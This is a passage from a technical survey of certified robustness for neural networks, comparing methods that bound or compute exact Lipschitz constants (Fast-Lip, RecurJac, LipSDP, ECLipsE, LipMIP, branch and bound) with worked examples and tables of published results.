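This loss is hard to avoid in general. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) cites a result by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang that finding the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient is equivalent to the NP-complete problem Max-Cut, even with one hidden layer. Fast-Lip is fast because it doesn't check whether the coordinates can reach their maxima together.

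The loss depends on the norm, as direct calculation on the example shows (R = 1 throughout):

| Norm of the perturbation | Exact L | Coordinate bound | Layer product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ℓ2 | 2 | 2.24 | 2 |
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 4 |

For ℓ1 perturbations, the dual norm is the largest single coordinate, so step 4 involves no sum and loses nothing. For ℓ2, the coordinate bound is worse than the layer product, and this also happens in some trained networks. Weng and colleagues report ℓ2 radii for six large networks, and on two of them the layer product certified a radius about three times as large as Fast-Lip did (for example, 0.177 against 0.065 on a four-layer MNIST network). Both bounds are valid, so one can compute both and keep the smaller L.

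### How far Fast-Lip gets with depth

The ℓ∞ results below are averages over 100 test images with random target classes. Fast-Lin, in the third column, is the paper's other method. It uses the parallel lines to bound the margin without computing L, then finds the largest ball in which that bound stays positive.

| Network (layers × width) | Layer product | Fast-Lin | Fast-Lip | Attack distance | Fast-Lip time per image |
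|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.00263 | 0.03083 | 0.02512 | 0.1291 | 0.2 s |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 0.00007 | 0.02216 | 0.01236 | 0.1484 | 1.1 s |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.00001 | 0.00823 | 0.00264 | 0.1303 | 3.1 s |
| CIFAR, 5 × 2,048 | 0.00000 | 0.00170 | 0.00030 | 0.0235 | 78 s |
| CIFAR, 6 × 2,048 | 0.00000 | 0.00090 | 0.00007 | 0.0187 | 119 s |
| CIFAR, 7 × 1,024 | 0.00000 | 0.00134 | 0.00008 | 0.0218 | 29 s |

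Fast-Lip improves on the layer product by a factor of about 10 on the shallowest network and by much more on the deeper ones. But the attack distance is still 5 times the Fast-Lip radius with two layers and roughly 270 times the radius with six or seven. The running times are for one processor core.

On two small networks, most of the gap between the certified radius and the attack distance came from Fast-Lip's bound being loose rather than from weak attacks. The networks had only 20 neurons per layer, so Weng and colleagues could compute the true radius with Reluplex, an exact but very slow method. The true radius averaged 0.0777 with two layers and 0.0682 with three. The attack distances were within 4% and 19% of these values, but Fast-Lip certified only 0.0270 and 0.0142.

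Fast-Lin's radius is larger than Fast-Lip's in every row of the table. One reason is that Fast-Lin accounts for how little a neuron can contribute when it can barely switch on, whereas Fast-Lip counts the neuron's full slope as soon as it is unstable. For example, if a pre-activation ranges from −10 to 0.01, the neuron can add at most 0.01 to the next layer's input before weighting. In the two-input example, Fast-Lin certifies 5/12, or about 0.417, compared with Fast-Lip's 0.333. Fast-Lip does better for ℓ1 perturbations on the shallowest MNIST network, where it certifies 5.10 and Fast-Lin 3.88.

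### Using the signs that are already known

With more than one hidden layer, the weights v_r are no longer fixed, because the margin's derivative with respect to an early neuron depends on which later neurons are on. Fast-Lip bounds each derivative with an interval and combines the intervals as if the derivatives varied independently, so the overall bound gets looser with every layer.

RecurJac reduces this loss by using the signs of the derivatives. Suppose the margin's derivatives with respect to two early neurons are 1 + a and 2 − a, where a is 0 or 1 depending on a later unstable neuron. Both early neurons are also unstable and connect to the same input with weight 1. Each derivative can be as large as 2, so interval bounds put the margin's maximum slope with respect to that input at 4. But both derivatives are positive whatever a is, so the slope is largest when both early neurons are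 on, and it is then (1 + a) + (2 − a) = 3.

When a derivative's sign is known, RecurJac can fix the neuron at its worst setting and merge it into the neighbouring weights. This leaves the same kind of problem for a network with one layer fewer, and the algorithm repeats the step. Where a sign is unknown, it uses intervals instead. For ℓ∞ it also adds the gradient coordinates with known signs before bounding them, which lets opposing terms cancel. That doesn't help in the two-input example, where the slope along x2 may have either sign, so the bound remains 3.

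RecurJac takes at most H times as long as Fast-Lip for a network with H layers. It works with any activation function whose slope lies between zero and some constant, such as the ReLU, sigmoid or tanh. For a ten-layer CIFAR network with up to 2,048 neurons per layer, RecurJac computed one Lipschitz constant in 10.5 seconds on one core. The baseline, printed as "FastLin" but presumably Fast-Lip, took 2.4 seconds. Two variants that work from the input forwards sometimes gave slightly smaller constants, but one took an hour and the other took five.

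Zhang and colleagues found that RecurJac's bounds were sometimes orders of magnitude smaller than Fast-Lip's in small balls. As the ball grows, RecurJac's bound levels off once every neuron is unstable, because a larger ball then adds no uncertainty. The resulting value holds for all inputs, and it was still orders of magnitude smaller than the layer product.

The certified radii improved less. For random targets and ℓ∞ perturbations, RecurJac raised the average radius from 0.0237 to 0.0287 on a three-layer MNIST network, and from 0.0188 to 0.0240 on a four-layer one. On adversarially trained versions of these networks, it raised the average radius from 0.118 to 0.138 and from 0.053 to 0.086, respectively. The adversarial training used perturbations of up to 0.3, so even the improved radii are less than half that size.

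If one coordinate of the gradient keeps its sign throughout a ball, the gradient can't be zero anywhere in it, so a gradient-based search can't stall on a flat patch there. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest such ball for the score of the digit 1 on MNIST networks with leaky ReLUs (ReLUs that keep a small slope below zero). For the two-layer network, the guarantee covered all inputs, and the balls were smaller in deeper networks.

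### The backward pass as a graph

In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) treat the gradient calculation as another network to bound. They work with the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the individual scores. At a kink, they use the Clarke Jacobian (called the generalized Jacobian in the first section), which contains every weighted average of the Jacobians in the adjoining regions.

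For a network with n layers and weight matrices W_1 to W_n, backpropagation computes

J_n = W_n, and then J_i = J_(i+1)·Δ_i·W_i for each earlier layer i,

ending with J_1, the Jacobian with respect to the input. Δ_i is a diagonal matrix of ReLU slopes, with 1 for a neuron that is on, 0 for one that is off, and anything between 0 and 1 at a kink. If a neuron is unstable in the ball, the method allows its slope to be anything from 0 to 1.

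Shi and colleagues attach these steps to the network's ordinary computation graph, with the norm of J_1 as the final output. They can then apply linear bound propagation, the line-substitution technique that gave the neuron ranges, to the combined graph. It starts from the norm and works through J_1, J_2 and so on to J_n, which is a known weight matrix.

Two operations in the computation need their own linear bounds. The first is the absolute value in the norm. Its graph is V-shaped, so the straight line joining any two points on it is an upper bound between them.

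The second is the product of a Jacobian entry J and an unstable neuron's slope. For a given J, this product can be anything between 0 and J. Suppose earlier steps bound J between −1.5 and 1.5. RecurJac's intervals allow the product to be anything from −1.5 to 1.5, whatever J is. Shi and colleagues instead bound the product between the lines 0.5J − 0.75 and 0.5J + 0.75. At J = 1.5, these give the exact range, 0 to 1.5. They prove that no other pair of valid lines is tighter, and that replacing the lines with intervals turns their method into RecurJac. In general, if J ranges from a negative L to a positive U, the area between the two lines is ½(U − L)², half that of the intervals.

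### Splitting the unstable neurons

Better lines don't improve the bound for the two-input network. The slope along x1 is never positive, so its absolute value is a1 + a2. The slope along x2 ranges from −1 to 1, so the line above its absolute value is the constant 1. The total is a1 + a2 + 1, which can again be as large as 3.

Branch and bound removes this slack by splitting the problem into cases. If the first neuron is on, the gradient is (−1 − a2, −1 + a2). Both signs are now known, so the absolute values sum to (1 + a2) + (1 − a2) = 2 for any a2. If the first neuron is off, the gradient is (−a2, a2), and the sum is 2·a2, which is at most 2. The bound for the whole ball is the larger of the two cases, so L = 2. The certificate is 0.5, which equals the true radius even though the second neuron is still unstable. Fast-Lip would still give 2 + 1 = 3 in the first case because it maximizes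 each coordinate separately.

In a larger network, the algorithm repeatedly takes the cases with the loosest bounds and splits each in two, with one unstable neuron on in the first and off in the second. It chooses the neuron by the area between its two lines, weighted by how strongly it affects the final norm. Every case always has a valid bound, so the algorithm can stop at any time and report the largest bound.

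### Network sizes, tightness and running times

Shi and colleagues compared bounds on the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector. Smaller bounds are tighter. The synthetic data have 16 input coordinates, and the image results are averages over 100 test examples. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network | Layer product | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | With branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
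| Synthetic, fully connected, width 64 | 33.0 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 16.3 |
| Synthetic, fully connected, width 128 | 49.4 | 47.2 | 35.7 | 28.7 |
| MNIST, 3-layer fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 397 |
| MNIST, 4-layer CNN | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 5,459 |
| CIFAR-10, 4-layer CNN | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | not run |
| CIFAR-10, 6-layer CNN | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | not run |
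| TinyImageNet, 6-layer CNN | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | not run |

Without branching, the method took 5 seconds per image on the fully connected MNIST network, 8 on the MNIST CNN, 11 and 30 on the two CIFAR-10 networks, and 137 on the TinyImageNet network. RecurJac's own software couldn't handle the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks, so Shi and colleagues computed its results for those networks by putting its intervals into their own code.

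With a 60-second time limit, branching lowered the bound by 42% for the fully connected MNIST network but by only 0.3% for the MNIST CNN. A larger network may have so many unstable neurons that a minute of branching resolves very few of them.

These results show which bound is tightest more clearly than how close it is to the exact constant. In the main comparison, an exact method finished within its time limit on only one kind of network, the fully connected one of width 32 on the synthetic data. The exact constant there was 12.13. The new bound without branching was about 1% higher, at 12.28, and RecurJac was also close, at 12.38. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* describes the method as nearly as tight as exact mixed-integer programming, but this comparison supports that only for a very small network.

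The bounds for the large networks are still too loose for useful certificates. Each bound covers the whole score vector, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is the margin divided by twice the bound. Even with a large margin of 10, the radius for the TinyImageNet network would be 0.0002. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a twentieth of one step in an 8-bit image. The radius for the six-layer CIFAR-10 network would be about 0.000005, even though its bound is 348 times smaller than the layer product. Bounding each margin separately should give larger radii, but they would have to be several orders of magnitude larger to approach typical attack distances.

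The same bounds are also useful when only the sign of a slope matters. Shi and colleagues trained a network to predict high income from census data, and asked whether its score always rises with a given feature when the others stay fixed. They proved this for age on 40% of test examples and for weekly working hours on 98%, compared with 32% and 95% using RecurJac. The proof only requires the lower bound on the slope to be above zero, so it can succeed even when the upper bound is far too high.

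### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies neuron ranges and Jacobian bounds to control barrier functions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system stays within a safe region. The proof depends on both the function's value and its gradient. The method bounds each layer's Jacobian by linear functions of the input, then combines the layers from last to first. The resulting bounds can follow how the gradient changes across a region of inputs, which a single interval per coordinate can't do.

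For the ℓ2 norm, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) uses the range of each neuron's slope in the ball to compute a bound related to semidefinite programming. It proves that narrowing the slope ranges never makes the bound larger, so better neuron ranges help here too.

*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) keeps a lower and an upper bound on L while it divides the input region. It uses exact values in the parts it has fully resolved and relaxations in the rest, so a user who stops early knows how far the bounds could be from L. *ExLipBaB* (2026) also returns both bounds, which meet at the exact constant if it runs to completion. It covers piecewise linear networks in general, including those that use GroupSort, an activation function that sorts small groups of values instead of setting negative ones to zero as ReLU does.

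## Semidefinite programs and exact computation

Bounding each gradient coordinate separately works well for ℓ1 perturbations, but for ℓ2 it can give a looser bound than the layer product. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which bounds the ℓ2 constant without bounding each coordinate separately. LipSDP compares the network at two inputs and uses the fact that each neuron's output cannot change faster than its activation function allows.

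### From slope limits to a matrix inequality

Suppose that between two inputs a neuron's pre-activation changes by Δz and its output by Δa. For a ReLU, Δa/Δz always lies between 0 and 1, which is the same as saying that

Δa·(Δz − Δa) ≥ 0.

If an activation function's slopes lie between α and β, a change Δz in its input and the resulting change Δa in its output satisfy the constraint (Δa − αΔz)·(βΔz − Δa) ≥ 0. The values of α and β are 0 and 1 for tanh, and 0 and ¼ for the sigmoid.

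Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W_2·φ(W_1x + b_1) + b_2, where φ applies the activation function to each neuron. An input change Δx produces Δz = W_1Δx, and the output changes by W_2Δa. LipSDP looks for the smallest ρ such that, for some multipliers λ_i ≥ 0,

‖W_2Δa‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2·Σ λ_i·Δa_i·(Δz_i − Δa_i) ≤ 0

for every Δx and Δa. The sum is never negative for changes that the network can actually produce. The first two terms therefore cannot add up to more than zero, so the output changes by at most √ρ times ‖Δx‖, and √ρ is an upper bound on L.

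The left-hand side is a quadratic function of Δx and Δa, so the condition can be written with a matrix. For ReLU the program is to minimise ρ subject to

[ −ρI , W_1ᵀT ; TW_1 , W_2ᵀW_2 − 2T ] ⪯ 0,

where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks, I is the identity matrix, T is a diagonal matrix holding the multipliers, and "⪯ 0" means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The block −ρI accounts for the size of the input change and W_2ᵀW_2 for the size of the output change. The blocks containing T carry the neurons' slope limits. (For general limits, the off-diagonal blocks gain a factor of α + β, and the first block gains the term −2αβ·W_1ᵀTW_1.) The matrix depends linearly on ρ and the multipliers, which makes this a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem that standard solvers can solve to its global minimum.

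A function of one variable shows what the method gains:

f(x) = ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−1 − x).

The network's slope is −1 between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere, so L = 1. Each layer has operator norm √2, so the layer product is 2. This overestimates L because the two layers' directions of greatest stretching do not align. With both multipliers set to 1, the matrix inequality holds at ρ = 1, so LipSDP gives the exact constant. On the two-input network, LipSDP and the layer product both give the exact constant, 2.

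The biases b_1 and b_2 do not appear in the matrix, so the bound must hold for every choice of them. For example, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x) has slope 2 between −1 and 1, whereas the slope of ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−1 − x) never exceeds 1. The two functions have the same weights, so LipSDP gives a bound of 2 for both.

This affects how to read the original evidence that LipSDP's bounds are tight. Fazlyab and colleagues compared the bounds with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treated as a lower bound on L. This norm is the network's slope where every neuron is on, and it can exceed L if no input turns them all on, as happens with the second function. The comparison is still informative, because large enough biases would turn every neuron on at some input, so no valid bound computed from the weights alone can be smaller than this norm. LipSDP's bounds came close to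 it for MNIST networks with five hidden layers, so any large improvement there would have to use the biases.

### The published correction

LipSDP has three variants. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, and LipSDP-Neuron uses one per neuron. LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons and was supposed to be the most accurate, but Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that it is wrong.

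The extra terms rest on a lemma about neurons with the same activation function. According to the lemma, the difference between two neurons' output changes, divided by the difference between their pre-activation changes, stays within the activation function's slope limits, which are 0 and 1 for ReLU. In the counterexample, one ReLU's pre-activation rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's rises from 0 to 1. The first pre-activation rises by 0.5 more than the second, but the first output rises by 1 less because it stays at 0. The ratio is −2, outside these limits. The original proof shifts each neuron's activation function to start from that neuron's own pre-activation, then wrongly treats the shifted functions as identical.

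The variant can reduce the bound to almost zero, even when the true Lipschitz constant is not small. Pauli and colleagues give an example of a tanh network with two hidden neurons and equal input weights. It approximates a cosine, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. If T contains only the term for the pair, TW_1 is zero and the matrix inequality holds for every positive ρ. The variant would therefore falsely imply that the network is constant and that every certified radius is infinite.

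The theorem remains valid when T is diagonal, as it is in LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer. However, the faulty lemma is still used. Luo and colleagues cite it in their 2026 review to define which matrices T may be, and *ExLipBaB* used LipSDP-Network by default in its comparisons on ReLU networks. For a small network that predicts wine quality, LipSDP-Network gave 1.30 and LipSDP-Neuron gave 1.84, while the exact constant was 1.74. Computing five million gradients on a grid took under three seconds and had already given a norm of 1.677. For a network trained on bike-sharing data, LipSDP-Network gave 5,895, while the exact constant was 10,802. *ExLipBaB* calls the first result implausible and links the second to convergence problems, but the disproved lemma could explain both.

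### Making the bound local

The ordinary slope limits for a ReLU, 0 and 1, cover all inputs, so LipSDP bounds the global constant. Within a ball, the range of each neuron's pre-activation can narrow these limits. Both limits are 1 for a neuron that is always on and 0 for one that is always off, so only unstable neurons keep the full interval. The limits can also narrow for smooth activations. For example, if a tanh neuron's pre-activation stays between 1 and 2, its slope stays between about 0.07 and 0.42. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* generalises the matrix inequality to allow different limits for each neuron.

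Local limits also make the bound depend on the biases, because the neuron ranges do. In the two-input network, the input (0, 1) has pre-activations of 1 and −1 and a margin of 1. Within an ℓ2 ball of radius 1/√2, neither pre-activation can change by more than 1, so the first neuron is always on and the second always off. The bound falls from 2 to √2, and the certificate rises from 0.5 to 1/√2 (about 0.707). This is also the true radius, since the classes tie at (0.5, 1.5).

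### Splitting the program layer by layer

The matrix has a row and column of blocks for every hidden layer, so the program becomes slow to solve for deeper networks. On a nine-core processor, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for 3,000, which is close to cubic growth. Fazlyab and colleagues handled a network of 500 layers with 100 neurons each by cutting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds. This took 708 seconds, or 216 seconds with one multiplier per layer. But multiplying the bounds assumes that the worst directions line up at every cut, as the layer product assumes between all layers.

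Later methods use the fact that only neighbouring layers share off-diagonal blocks. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) replaces the large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones, so the bound is no looser. An optional setting tightens the estimate for little extra computation, but this setting is safe only if the terms it adds do not depend on the disproved lemma.

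ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani published in 2024, eliminates the layers one at a time. Its steps follow from ordinary block elimination. Number the weight matrices W_1 to W_N, let Λ_i be the diagonal matrix of multipliers for hidden layer i (the earlier T, rescaled by 2/ρ), and start with X_0 = I. For a ReLU network with the global slope limits, compute

X_i = Λ_i − ¼·Λ_i·W_i·X_(i−1)⁻¹·W_iᵀ·Λ_i

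for each hidden layer in turn. Every X_i must have only positive eigenvalues. The square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_N·X_(N−1)⁻¹·W_Nᵀ is then an upper bound on L. X_i passes on everything that the later layers need to know about the earlier ones, so the amount of work grows linearly with depth.

To choose the multipliers, ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program at each layer that involves the weights of consecutive layers, whereas the faster ECLipsE-Fast uses a formula. One natural formula gives all neurons in a layer the same multiplier, λ = 2/s, where s is the largest eigenvalue of W_i·X_(i−1)⁻¹·W_iᵀ. This choice maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of X_i.

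On the one-variable function above, the formula gives λ = 1 and a bound of √2 ≈ 1.41. As λ approaches 2 from below, the bound approaches the true constant of 1. The formula doesn't find these better values because it doesn't use the next layer's weights. In deeper networks, even the small programs may miss the best combination of multipliers because they fix each layer's multipliers before reaching the last layers.

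*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* adds local slope limits to this procedure. At each layer it refines the neurons' ranges, narrows their slope limits, and uses those limits to compute the next matrix. One version replaces the small programs with formulas and needs no semidefinite solver. The paper reports speedups of several orders of magnitude over traditional semidefinite methods, and bounds that approach the norm of the Jacobian at the centre as the region shrinks. This convergence is a useful check on the method but weak evidence that the bounds are tight in larger balls, since a small enough region usually leaves almost no uncertainty about the slopes.

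(The paper also says that LipSDP's cost grows exponentially with depth. That is hard to reconcile with *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which describes LipSDP as a polynomial-time method, although one that still scales much worse than the layer product.)

In *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, Wang et al. instead turn the program into an eigenvalue optimisation problem, which they scale to ImageNet networks. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) adds a test of whether a computed local bound is exact.

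### Programs for ℓ∞

Multiplying an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant by √d, where d is the number of input coordinates, always gives a valid constant for ℓ∞ perturbations, because an ℓ∞ change of size ε has ℓ2 length at most √d·ε. This factor is 28 for MNIST and about 55 for CIFAR, which usually makes the resulting certificate very small.

The alternative is to bound the gradient's ℓ1 norm directly. In the two-input network, this norm is the largest value of

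−a1·(t1 + t2) − a2·(t1 − t2),

where each t lies between −1 and 1 and supplies a sign, and each a lies between 0 and 1 and stands for a neuron's slope. The expression is a polynomial of degree two, and each further hidden layer raises the degree by one. Maximising it exactly is hard in general, so programs of this kind maximise a relaxed version. A standard semidefinite relaxation writes each a as (1 + s)/2 with s = ±1, replaces every sign by a unit vector, and replaces products by inner products. Working this out for the example gives 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which lies between the coordinate bound of 3 and the exact constant of 2.

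According to *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Latorre and colleagues treat Lipschitz estimation as sparse polynomial optimisation and relax the problem in several ways. Jordan and Dimakis say that this method requires smooth activations. In *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, Pauli et al. derive ℓ2 and ℓ∞ semidefinite programs for GroupSort and its two-value version, MaxMin. *ExLipBaB* compared the ℓ2 bounds with the exact constants on three small MaxMin networks. The bounds were 2.87 (exact 2.79), 4.70 (exact 4.23) and 8.83 (exact 4.49), so they exceeded the exact constants by 3% to 97%.

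### Exact computation by on–off pattern

A ReLU network's gradient is constant for each on–off pattern of its neurons. For a small network, one can therefore list the patterns that occur in the ball and take the largest dual norm. The two-input network has four:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Where it happens | Gradient of the margin | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 > \|x2\| | (−2, 0) | 2 |
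| on | off | x2 > \|x1\| | (−1, −1) | 2 |
| off | on | x2 < −\|x1\| | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| off | off | x1 < −\|x2\| | (0, 0) | 0 |

The ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around (0.5, 0) contains inputs of all four kinds, so the exact ℓ∞ constant is 2 and the certificate is again 0.5, the true radius. The relaxed bounds for this ball give smaller certificates:

| Method | Bound on the ℓ∞ constant | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
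| Layer product | 4 | 0.25 |
| Fast-Lip | 3 | 0.333 |
| LipSDP, converted from ℓ2 | 2.83 | 0.354 |
| Semidefinite relaxation for ℓ∞ | 2.41 | 0.414 |
| Exact | 2 | 0.5 |

Larger networks have too many patterns to list, so exact methods try to rule out most of them.

### LipMIP

Jordan and Dimakis hand the search to a mixed-integer programming solver, which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Their method, LipMIP, gives every hidden neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the constraints

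l·(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u·a

force a to be 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. (The paper's appendix prints different inequalities for this step. They would exclude valid inputs with z = −0.5, for example, so they should not be copied into new code.)

Backpropagation multiplies derivatives by these on–off variables. A product y = a·v is not linear, but if v lies between l ≤ 0 and u ≥ 0, four linear constraints describe it exactly:

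l·a ≤ y ≤ u·a and v − u·(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ v − l·(1 − a).

The constraints force y = v when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The gradient's absolute values can be encoded similarly, and the solver then maximises the dual norm over all inputs in the region. The ranges l and u come from the same interval calculations that Fast-Lip uses, and a neuron that is always on or always off needs no integer variable. LipMIP computes exact constants for ℓ1 and ℓ∞. If the user stops it early, it still returns a valid upper bound.

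Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly makes it possible to measure the errors of other methods. Jordan and Dimakis trained small networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons to tell the handwritten digits 1 and 7 apart, and computed their constants over ℓ∞ balls of size 0.1. They also trained networks with ten inputs and 70 hidden neurons on synthetic data, and computed those constants over the whole unit cube. The errors below are relative to the exact constant.

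| Method | Kind of result | Error, MNIST | Time, MNIST | Error, synthetic | Time, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | lower bound | −42% | 0.33 s | −33% | 0.30 s |
| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | 20.6 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | exact | 0 | 69.2 s | 0 | 38.8 s |
| LipMIP with fractional a | upper bound | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
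| LipSDP | upper bound if T is diagonal | +114% | 20.6 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| Layer product | upper bound | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% | under 0.001 s |

On the MNIST networks, dividing the margin by CLEVER's estimate would give a radius 1.59 times the one the exact constant supports. This is direct evidence that sampling misses steep regions in trained networks, even with only 60 hidden neurons. CLEVER's fitted end-point recovered only five percentage points of the shortfall. On the synthetic data, CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high, so multiplying its estimates by a fixed safety factor would not make them reliable.

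Fast-Lip did better than LipSDP on MNIST and much worse on the synthetic data, probably because the regions differed. In a small ball, the neurons' ranges fix many of them as on or off, which helps Fast-Lip but not the global version of LipSDP. In the whole unit cube, many more neurons are likely to be unstable. The comparison also puts LipSDP at a disadvantage because it is an ℓ2 method.

Jordan and Dimakis also tracked the methods during training on a synthetic dataset and found that the methods' errors grew as training went on. A method that looks accurate on a network with random weights may therefore be much less accurate on a trained one. Using exact values, they found that penalising large weights produced a higher Lipschitz constant than training without a penalty.

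### Branch and bound over the input region

*LipBaB* introduced an exact method for ReLU networks that works for any ℓp norm, and *ExLipBaB* extends it to other piecewise linear networks. Like the branching method of Shi and colleagues, the algorithm repeatedly splits the case with the loosest bound, but its cases are parts of the input region, and it uses intervals to compute their bounds. Once no neuron can switch within a part, the algorithm can compute the norm of the Jacobian there exactly. It discards any part whose upper bound is below the largest exact value found so far, and it finishes when the highest remaining upper bound equals that value.

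The method took 37 seconds to find the global ℓ2 constant of a ReLU network with 11 inputs and 24 hidden neurons. A network with 13 inputs and 44 hidden neurons took almost 11 hours, and its MaxMin version had not finished after 24. The size of the region matters as much as the size of the network. These are the results for a MaxMin network with 11 inputs and two hidden layers of 24 neurons:

| Range of each input | Exact ℓ2 constant | Time |
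|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 3.32 | 5.1 s |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 3.61 | 40.4 s |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| −1 to 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |
| unlimited | 4.23 | 377 s |

A certificate requires only the Lipschitz constant in a ball around one input, so exact methods are more practical for certificates than their running times on the global constant suggest.

### Why large networks need approximations

Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing the global ℓ2 constant of a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis proved that for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, it is hard even to approximate the constant within a factor of nearly d, the number of inputs. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption that certain logic problems have no fast algorithm, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true constant, for any fixed c > 0.

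The proof builds a network from a graph, a set of points with some pairs joined by lines. For each point, the network has one input and one second-layer neuron. A point's neuron switches on only when the point's input is near 1 and the inputs of all the points joined to it are near −1, so the neurons of two joined points are never on together. Each neuron that is on adds exactly 1 to the gradient's ℓ1 norm. The network's ℓ∞ constant is therefore the size of the largest set of points with no two joined, which is known to be extremely hard to approximate.

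Any fast method that gives valid upper bounds for all ReLU networks must therefore be very loose on some of them. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't determine how loose a bound will be on a particular trained classifier. Some regions can still be easy, because if no neuron can switch anywhere in a ball, one gradient gives the exact constant, however large the network is.

### Choosing a method

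The choice of method depends first on whether the radius has to be certified, then on the norm and the size of the network. The sizes below are what researchers have tested, not firm limits.

| Result needed | Norm | Network | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact constant | ℓ1 or ℓ∞ | ReLU, about 70 hidden neurons | LipMIP |
| Exact constant, or bounds on both sides | any ℓp | piecewise linear, about 50 hidden neurons, preferably in a small region | ExLipBaB |
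| Upper bound | ℓ2 | up to about 3,000 hidden neurons | LipSDP-Neuron |
| Upper bound | ℓ2 | many layers | ECLipsE-Gen-Local |
| Upper bound | ℓ∞ | convolutional networks with about six layers | linear bounds on the Jacobian (Shi and colleagues) |
| Upper bound | any | any size | layer product |
| Estimate without proof | any | any network with usable gradients | CLEVER, or gradient ascent on the gradient norm |

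Which method gives the tightest upper bound depends on the norm, the region and the network, so computing more than one bound is worthwhile. For ℓ∞, a method designed for that norm usually gives a better bound than converting one from ℓ2.

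## Getting a larger certificate

The size of a certificate depends on how one uses the bound on L and on how the network was trained. For the two-input network at (0.5, 0), the margin is 1 and the true ℓ∞ radius is 0.5, but Fast-Lip's coordinate bound certified only 0.333. One can certify a larger radius from the same neuron ranges.

### Choosing the ball

Both pre-activations are 0.5 at this input and can change by up to 2R within an ℓ∞ ball of radius R around it. For R ≤ 0.25, both neurons are always on and the coordinate bound equals the exact constant, 2. The ratio g(x0)/L is then 0.5, but the certificate can't exceed R, so these balls certify at most 0.25. For R > 0.25, both neurons are unstable and the bound jumps to 3. The ratio drops to 0.333, so no single ball certifies more than 0.333.

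This trade-off between the cap and the ratio occurs in every network. The certificate is largest when the two are equal, and bisection can find that point. If the ratio is above R, the next run uses a larger ball, and otherwise a smaller one. Ten halvings narrow the search to about a thousandth of the starting interval and take ten runs of the bounding method. Each run gives a valid certificate, so the search can stop early and keep the largest one found.

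### Adding up the constant over growing balls

A single constant applies the steepest slope in the ball to the whole path from x0. But a point at distance t from x0 lies in the ball of radius t, so the constant for that smaller ball, L(t), already limits the slope there. Using it in the proof of the theorem gives

g(x0 + δ) ≥ g(x0) − ∫₀^‖δ‖ L(t) dt.

The label is guaranteed not to change while the integral is below the margin. L(t) never exceeds L(R) for t below R, so this certificate is at least as large as the one from any single ball.

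In the example, the margin falls at a rate of at most 2 over the first 0.25 of distance, so it loses at most 0.5. At a rate of at most 3, the remaining margin of 0.5 lasts for at least another 0.167, so the certificate is 0.417. In practice, one computes L on balls of a few different radii and applies each value to the shell between that ball and the next smaller one. With radii of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, this still gives a certificate of 0.4.

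The gain is larger where the margin starts out flat. At (−1, 0), the true ℓ2 radius is 2, but no single ball certified more than 1, even with exact constants. The exact L(t) is 0 up to t = 0.707, √2 from there to t = 1, and 2 beyond. Adding up the contributions from these three ranges certifies a radius of 1.79.

### Bounding the margin directly

Another way to get a larger certificate is to bound the margin directly instead of its slope, as Fast-Lin does. At (0.5, 0), by its linear bounds, the margin is at least 1.25 − 3R everywhere in the ball of radius R. This lower bound reaches zero at R ≈ 0.417, which is the radius Fast-Lin certifies. The growing balls gave the same radius.

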